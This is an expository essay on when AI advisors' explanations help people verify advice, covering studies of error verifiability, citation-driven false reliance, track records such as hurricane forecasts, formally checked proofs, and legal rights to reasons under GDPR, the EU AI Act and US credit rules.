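Even a person with a good detection rate won't notice every fault in the advisor. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. A test covering 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alarms were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alarms one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a model works across a population. The plant has to count outcomes over many pumps to find a fault like that.

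## Finding out whether an explanation helps the person check

People often catch only about a quarter of an advisor's mistakes. Giving up accuracy for an explanation makes sense only if the explanation helps people catch more mistakes without making them reject many more right answers. Many of the explanations researchers have tested instead made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

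### Explanations that work like certificates

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link. Similarly, a path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

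If people can verify its answers, even a very poor advisor is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time alone. The advisor is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts those answers and works out the other 90% alone, so the team's accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

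Fok and Weld looked for this pattern in 29 comparisons from earlier studies, checking whether the person and the AI achieved *complementary performance*, meaning that together they did better than either alone. In the five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer, every team achieved it. In the other 24, where the explanation did not, 21 teams failed. The remaining three succeeded, but people also did so when given only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. Because the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, the survey is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

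They also claim that for most tasks, no explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify. Most of the explanations in their survey showed which features had influenced the AI. In one example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The same kind of highlighting works well when the question is where Einstein was born and the highlighted sentence comes from a trusted encyclopedia.

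Finding a flaw in an explanation may not help much, because the answer may still be right and the person has to solve the problem from scratch to find out. Chance also limits what a person can verify, since nobody can confirm today that a pump will fail next month.

However, verification is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld expect that showing someone 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because it leaves little to search. Confirming the oil test is a similar partial check, since the engineer then only has to work out how long a pump with metal in its oil usually lasts.

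### How much work checking takes

People may not use an explanation even when it would let them check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much less work than solving the problem alone, but makes no difference when reading it takes about as much work.

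In one experiment, 340 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that chose one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take much longer to solve, it reduced overreliance on the AI and made people more accurate.

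The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People who had to trace these directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. When the researchers instead turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people in that group accepted no wrong answers. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

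The effort of checking also matters in the pump case. When each set of reasons took two hours to check, checking took about 68 hours for every mistake it prevented. If a trend chart let the engineer do the same check in six minutes, the time would fall to about 15 hours per mistake prevented, most of it spent inspecting the pumps for which she rejected the advice.

These experiments are good evidence that people check when checking is easy and worthwhile. They are weaker evidence that a real advisor can make checking easy, because the researchers gave every wrong answer a visible flaw. A real advisor's mistaken case for replacing a pump, for example, may consist entirely of true statements about vibration and oil.

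### Decisions that are hard to judge

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations helped only on easy decisions, which looks like the opposite result. The researchers asked 200 people to choose a person's profession from a short biography, with an AI's guess shown above it. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers analyzed the answers for 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

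Zhang and colleagues measured how difficult each biography was from the answers people gave without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

Here, *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five professions. If everyone chose the same one, the difficulty is 0. If people spread evenly over all five, as they would by guessing, *a* is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. If 60% chose the same one, the difficulty is 0.5.

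On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong guesses. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have done slight harm. The pattern was statistically significant for how often people accepted wrong guesses, but not for how often they chose the right profession. Even on easy biographies, people who saw the AI's wrong guess and its highlights did worse than people who had no AI.

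The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort, but it has one clear solution, which is easy to check when drawn. A biography takes the same effort to read whether or not it is ambiguous. If it could describe either a professor or a psychologist, a highlighted word won't show which is correct. Both results therefore fit Fok and Weld's thesis.

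In the engineer's hardest cases, where good engineers looking at the same readings would disagree about a pump, a list of the readings that influenced the advisor probably won't reveal its mistake. The advisor would do better to suggest another test whose result would favour one answer over the other.

### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

A convincing justification can make wrong answers harder to spot, so a developer needs a measure that counts harm as well as help. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose one called *error verifiability* in *Justified or Just Convincing?* A reader judges whether an answer is right, first from the question and answer alone and then with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was correct. They then calculate the share of second verdicts that are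 correct in each group. Error verifiability is the average of the four shares.

For example, suppose the checkable advisor gives recommendations for 100 pumps and 86 of them are right. The engineer judges each recommendation before and after she reads the reasons:

| Advisor's answer | Her verdict on the answer alone | Pumps | Correct verdicts once she has read the reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
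| Right | Accept | 70 | 63 | 0.90 |
| Right | Reject | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Accept | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Reject | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

Error verifiability is (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.20 + 0.75)/4 = 0.65. The reasons raised her correct verdicts from 74 to 80, but they rarely exposed a mistake she had missed at first, which is why one of the scores is only 0.20.

If she had accepted every answer unread, her error verifiability would have been (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, the same as if she had tossed a coin, even though she would have made 86 correct verdicts instead of 80. Reasons that never changed her mind would also score 0.5, because she would be right only in the two groups where she was right before.

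The score is useful for comparing explanations, but it doesn't measure how much the advice is worth to the plant. It gives the 4 pumps in the last row as much weight as the 70 in the first, and one different verdict among those 4 would change the score by about 0.06.

### Better models with equally convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers to measure how error verifiability changed during the training of other models. The released version of Tulu 3.1 was 56 percentage points more accurate on school mathematics than the version its developers started from, but its error verifiability changed little.

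Preference training, the stage of that training that steered the model towards answers raters preferred, even made mistakes harder to catch. The score for wrong answers that readers had accepted at first fell from 0.717 to 0.602 during this stage. Across seven models, the most accurate also tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because of their wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent and so removes clues that used to reveal mistakes. Alternatively, a better model may make its remaining mistakes on harder problems, where any reader would struggle. Sorting answers by the first verdict only partly controls for this. Either way, a developer can't assume that a more accurate model will give reasons that expose its errors.

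The researchers also tried to improve finished justifications by having a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in simpler language, without changing the answers. All three styles lowered error verifiability on school mathematics, by up to 0.08, and had small, mixed effects on competition problems. Making a model's less confident answers sound unsure worked no better than making all its answers sound unsure, because the models often failed to detect their own errors.

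Adding outside information did help. For mathematics, a model compared each justification with several alternative answers to the same problem and marked where they disagreed. This raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested. The same method didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and add notes about the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. A developer who has a stronger fact-checker could also use it to correct the answers, which might help more than better warnings.

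To compare the model readers with people, the researchers had nineteen undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. Each percentage comes from 152 judgments, so the difference is only four judgments. The students could apparently solve many of the problems themselves and gained nothing from the justifications. The model readers improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications when they had no room to work the problems out. The engineer is therefore likely to gain most from reasons she can follow about pumps she couldn't have judged alone.

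### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations are one way to bring in outside information. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and gave a final answer.

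Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. To see how well they had used the advice, Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which physicians switched to CORA's answer when they had been wrong and CORA was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which physicians kept their own answer when they had been right and CORA was wrong.

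Ideally, both would be 100%. The first was 64.3% and the second 64.6%, but both depended heavily on whether the physician thought that a citation supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Relative self-reliance | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look checked.

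The table also shows why physicians trusted supportive citations. It covers 144 cases in which a citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them, or 84%, so switching to its answer was usually sensible. Physicians who always switched would have been right 121 times, while the actual physicians were right 101 times. The citations were informative, but they gave physicians little help in telling the 23 cases where CORA was wrong from the 121 where it was right.

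The two self-reliance figures come from so few cases that the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%. The comparison also wasn't randomised. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously. Wrong answers with supportive-looking citations may also have come from harder questions. Because every physician saw citations, the study can't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations and how much from CORA's answer or a second look at the question.

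### Evidence that people open

An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) did compare answers with and without sources, with more encouraging results. According to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), people overrelied less on a language model when its responses listed sources, but they opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their contents, since Kim and colleagues had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information.

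Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to consider an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each person could open the two documents used as evidence for a verdict without leaving the page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation, just the verdict and a certainty score.

This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People used 73.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no clear difference. But only 55% and 57% of people in the groups with explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without them, so some people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

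Everyone in this experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how much the evidence improved decisions. The AI was also wrong half the time, and people who doubted it could choose "do more research" without penalty. An engineer with a production schedule to meet may be less cautious. Still, the difference in how many people opened the evidence is a good reason to put a pump's vibration chart next to the recommendation instead of in a linked file.

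### When accuracy rises but people catch fewer errors

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises another finding by Kim and colleagues, that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Readers can notice an inconsistency in the explanation and use it to question the answer.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether people would notice disagreement between parts of an AI's analysis. They asked 240 people to decide whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that considered both photographs and technical data. Some people saw only the AI's overall answer. Others also saw explanations, its separate conclusions from the photographs and the data, or both. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly.

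| | Overall answer only | With separate conclusions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the extra information, people simply agreed with the AI more often, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. A developer who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that the information helped them check. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been 55.8% with the overall answer and 56.4% with everything.

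Showing people the AI's separate conclusions made almost no difference unless the conclusions agreed. For cars where they did, people followed 80.0% of the AI's right answers, up from 70.8% without the conclusions, but rejected only 25.0% of its wrong answers, down from 37.5%. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, even though both conclusions came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its conclusions agreed.

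The explanations by themselves were less harmful. They led people to follow right answers more often, and the small drop in how often people rejected wrong ones could be due to chance. But they didn't help people catch mistakes, much as the image explanations in the trial of biased medical advice didn't protect clinicians.

An explanation can also draw attention away from the case. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 nurses and ward managers six suggested changes to a shift plan with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Eye tracking showed that they typically spent 64% of their time looking at the plan itself when reasons were given, down from 71% without them. The researchers didn't measure whether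 people accepted the right suggestions, so this loss of attention may have been harmless. But an engineer who reads about a vibration chart instead of looking at it could miss something.

### How to test an explanation

Suppose the plant tries two additions to the checkable advisor's answers, a trend chart and a fluent paragraph of reasons. With the answer alone, the engineer accepts 93% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she is right 70% of the time. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

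| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Team accuracy, advisor right 86% of the time | Team accuracy, advisor right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 93% | 25% | 86.6% | 65.7% |
| With the chart | 91% | 45% | 88.1% | 71.0% |
| With the paragraph | 98% | 20% | 87.4% | 65.2% |

Both additions raise team accuracy while the advisor performs as usual, but only the chart helps the engineer check. If the plant buys an unfamiliar type of pump and the advisor becomes less reliable, the chart becomes more valuable and the paragraph makes her decisions slightly worse. A test has to include enough right and wrong answers to tell these two effects apart:

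1. Collect past cases with known outcomes, including the advisor's real mistakes and the explanations it gave for them. Mistakes that someone invents for the test may be too easy to spot.
2. Show some cases with the answer alone, some with the evidence and some with the full explanation. Choose between these at random for each case, and don't show anyone the same case twice.
3. Ask some readers for their own answer before they see the advice, so that you can calculate the two reliance rates. Let others see the advice immediately, because people may hold on to an answer once they have written it down.
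4. Vary the quality of the evidence separately from the correctness of the answer. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports the answer, merely matches its topic or contradicts it, and with no evidence. Readers who are just as willing to accept a wrong answer with evidence that only matches the topic are not checking whether it supports the answer.
5. Count the right answers that readers accept and the wrong answers that they reject, and record how long each decision takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 45% in wrong answers rejected, the test needs about 90 wrong answers with the explanation and 90 without. If wrong answers are as rare as in normal use, that means about 1,300 cases, so the developer will have to combine results from many engineers.
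6. Calculate team accuracy from these rates, at the advisor's usual accuracy and at a lower one. Give up accuracy for the explanation only if readers reject more wrong answers with it and the gain outweighs any right answers they lose.

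## Deciding when good results are enough and when reasons are required

A plant that has collected 1,300 cases to test an explanation can also use them to measure how often the advisor was right. If the advisor was right often enough, the engineer may not need the explanation. But some decisions require reasons no matter how good the advisor's record is, because someone other than the decision-maker is entitled to them.

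### The argument from medicine

Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for over half a century, even though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible reasons have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

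This history supports an argument for accurate but opaque advisors. When people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than a theory of why something should work. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system for its explanations may therefore harm patients, and the explanations may still be wrong.

The argument is weaker for pumps. Engineers know how bearings wear and why worn bearings vibrate, so a reason based on vibration deserves more confidence than an untested theory of cancer. The argument is also based only on the advisors' accuracy, but the engineer may ignore the more accurate advisor. As the asthma rule showed, a good record supports only the decision that someone has tested.

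### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory of this kind of trust called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor doesn't have to follow its steps. The theory lists four kinds of evidence for reliability, which the plant could collect for the accurate advisor:

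- **Verification and validation.** The plant compares the advisor's answers with known solutions and with measurements, for example from pumps that mechanics have taken apart.
- **Robustness analysis.** The developer changes arbitrary choices in how the model was built and sees whether the answers change.
- **A history of use.** The plant records where the advisor has succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Pump specialists judge whether the advisor suits the task.

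Durán and Jongsma also criticise a common alternative, which is to use a second program to explain the opaque one, for example by showing which features affected its output. The doctor has no good reason to believe the second program unless someone can show that it describes the first correctly, and it may be just as hard to follow. Durán and Jongsma still count such explanations as further evidence that the first program is reliable, but not as sufficient evidence.

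Their criticism applies to claims about what happened inside the model, not to reasons the engineer can check for herself, such as metal in the oil.

Even a justified belief may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. The first was that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

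An advisor can narrow the gap without explaining its prediction. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a medical system should rank several suitable treatments instead of naming only the most effective one, and that patients should also hear about risks and side effects. A patient who cares more about avoiding pain than living longer can then choose accordingly. Similarly, knowing the chance of failure lets the plant weigh the cost of a breakdown.

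### When a record is good enough

A record can replace reasons only if it contains enough similar cases. Suppose the accurate advisor was right about 92 of 100 pumps. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, so it might be no better than the checkable advisor. If it was right about 920 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 90% and 94%.

Judging whether an advisor can prevent rare disasters takes even more cases. An advisor that has judged 100 pumps without missing a dangerous fault could still miss one in about 3% of cases. A plant that can't tolerate that rate needs a longer record or some other safeguard.

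The plant also has to find out quickly whether the advice was right. If the engineer keeps a pump, she learns over the following months whether it fails, but if she replaces it, she doesn't learn whether it would have lasted. An advisor that always recommended replacement would never cause a breakdown, so its record would look excellent to anyone who didn't count the cost of the replacements. To correct for this, mechanics can open the pumps they remove and record the wear.

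Finally, circumstances have to stay much the same. A record from pumps that move clean water is weak evidence about pumps that move slurry, and an update to the model can make the record out of date. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

When all three conditions hold, the engineer can reasonably rely on advice she can't check. Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, relying on a trusted source is similarly reasonable, provided that people's trust responds to how reliable the source is.

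### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center meets these conditions unusually well. Its forecasters predict a storm's position and strength every six hours, for times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, they compare each prediction with what the storm did. In 2025, the first year they used AI models, they issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern North Pacific.

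Google DeepMind trained one of those models on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, according to *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model predicts a storm's strength from data 100 times coarser than traditional models use, although forecasters had thought this required very detailed data. Even its developers can't fully explain how it does this so accurately, which is still an open research question.

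Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for 2025. These are the average distances, in nautical miles, between the predicted and actual positions of the storms:

| Forecast made | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
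| 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The model did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September, the model was beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

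*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore in October 2026. Conventional models calculate their forecasts from the physics of the atmosphere, so a forecaster who insisted on a physical explanation, instead of relying on a model's record, would have had a reason to prefer the wrong forecast.

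A low average error might just mean that the storms were easy to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore also calculate a forecast's *skill*:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but uses no data on the state of the atmosphere. Its average error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles. The average error was 77% lower for DeepMind's model and 72% lower for the official forecasts.

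The plant could do the same. If 60% of its pumps are fit to keep, an advisor that always answered "keep" would be wrong 40% of the time. The accurate advisor is wrong 8% of the time, so its skill is 80%. If 90% of pumps were fit to keep, the same error rate would mean a skill of only 20%.

The hurricane record has limits too. The five-day figures for the Atlantic come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms, so they are weaker evidence than 59 separate cases would be. In 2026, the Atlantic had ten named storms, but only one became a hurricane (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The eastern Pacific had twenty, and ten became hurricanes.

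A record of accuracy for one model or task also doesn't carry over to another. Local 10 describes a European AI model that predicted storms' tracks in 2025 about as well as DeepMind's did, but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have.

### What the forecasters still do

Hurricane forecasters combine model predictions with their own judgment. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center says that an individual model's predictions can change wildly from one cycle to the next. Specialists decide which models best fit a storm and blend their forecasts. They also study live data from aircraft and satellites to judge the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

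The table shows that these adjustments don't reliably improve track forecasts, since the model alone was more accurate in four of the six comparisons. But Local 10 explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent, because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

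This case supports trading accuracy for advice that people can act on, which is different from trading it for explanations. The pump engineer might make the same trade. If the advisor changes its answer every day as new readings come in, she can't book a crane or order parts, so she may be better off with an advisor that changes its answer only when several readings agree.

### Letting a program do the checking

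A person also needs neither reasons nor a record if something else can check the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge didn't publish it because it was so hard to read. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

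Instead, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
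2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker got through the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Reading it would have taken far longer.

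The mathematicians still had to trust the checkers, but a checker is much smaller than the proofs it checks and can be reused for other proofs, so it makes sense to examine it thoroughly. Huxiu reports that Claude, which had helped to find the proof, also wrote one of the checkers. That checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Other people had written several of the other checkers, and all of them accepted the proof.

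The certificate shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians who have proved results by assuming it can now rely on those results without understanding the proof. But the certificate doesn't show why the hypothesis is true or which new ideas the proof contains. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining those ideas.

For many mathematicians, that explanation is the main point. Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. So whether an advisor needs to give reasons for a theorem depends on whether the person wants to use it or understand it.

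Outside checks work only when someone can state exactly what counts as a right answer. A program can check that a proposed maintenance schedule never sends one crew to two places at once. But if nobody wrote down that the crane is unavailable on Fridays, the schedule can pass every check and still fail. No program can check in advance a prediction that a pump will break down next month, because the answer depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

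### Laws that give people a right to reasons

A good record or a proof checker helps the person who makes the decision. Some laws also protect the people whom the decision affects.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15 gives people who are subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

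A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment suggested that the customer couldn't afford it. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it, but the company might meet the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

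These rules can apply even when a person is involved in the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rules may therefore still apply when a bank employee nearly always follows an opaque advisor.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI's help. Article 86 applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Someone significantly affected by an organisation's decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right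 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so developers should check which text and dates now apply.

US law has required reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A reason such as "length of residence" can therefore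 be enough.

The Court's ruling and the US credit rules therefore require faithful explanations. Suppose a bank's advisor recommends refusing a loan because of an obscure pattern in the applicant's spending, but the bank tells the applicant that their income was too low. The notice is false if income played no part in the decision, even if the income figure is correct and a loan officer would find it a good reason to refuse. Unlike the engineer with her oil test, the bank can't substitute a sound reason that its advisor didn't use.

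The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead applies a test of whether advice can be checked. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well it explains its findings. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but the test is part of the law.

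If opaque software fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device and, depending on the risk, require evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, the law lets a developer rely on either a clinician's review or a regulator's oversight. This division makes sense if clinicians review the reasons, but the experiments on wrong medical advice suggest that they often miss mistakes, and a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review anything.

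### Why someone might have a right to reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (2022), by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, offers a moral argument for such laws. People spend much of their lives under institutions that have power over them, such as employers, schools and welfare offices. Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within the institution.

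People need explanations both before and after a decision. An applicant who knows what a bank looks for can pay off a debt before applying for a loan, and one who knows why the bank refused can point out that a debt on their record belongs to someone else with the same name. If the bank gives no reasons, then even with an advisor that is right 99% of the time, the other 1% of applicants have no way to show that it made a mistake.

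The argument does not depend on whether explanations make decisions more accurate on average. It also explains why the pump case is different, since the pump has no interests to defend and no one applies to have it kept. A worker injured by a breakdown would have a strong claim to an account of the decision, but the plant could give one by describing how it tested the advisor and what the engineer did with the advice.

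One objection to requiring reasons is that an institution can meet the requirement with a plausible explanation that may be false. Developers often explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler one to its answers and describing the simpler model. The two models may agree on most cases but reach their answers differently. A loan applicant who acts on the explanation might pay off a debt that never affected the decision and be refused again. The explanation would make the bank look accountable while damaging the applicant's ability to plan, which it was supposed to protect.

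*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users understand how an opaque system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The last benefit is limited, because such an explanation may help a clinician find a sound argument for a treatment without showing why the system recommended it.

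The objection is therefore a good argument against false reasons, but not against the right itself. A bank can test an explanation by changing the factor it named and running the model again. If the bank planned to cite an applicant's income as the reason for a refusal, but a higher income would not have changed the answer at all, it should not give that reason. If it can't find reasons that pass such tests, it should use a model whose reasons it can read, even if that model is somewhat less accurate. Rudin's work on readable models suggests that the loss of accuracy may be small for tabular data such as credit records.

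### What the public prefers

People like explanations but often choose accuracy when they can't have both. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretability across many uses of AI, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But under those same conditions, they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two.

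Someone waiting for a scarce donated organ has more reason than usual to want both an accurate decision and an explanation of it. If they can have only one, they still have reason to choose accuracy, because they may die from a wrong decision but not from a missing explanation.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public, that spent five days considering AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important for recruitment and criminal justice.

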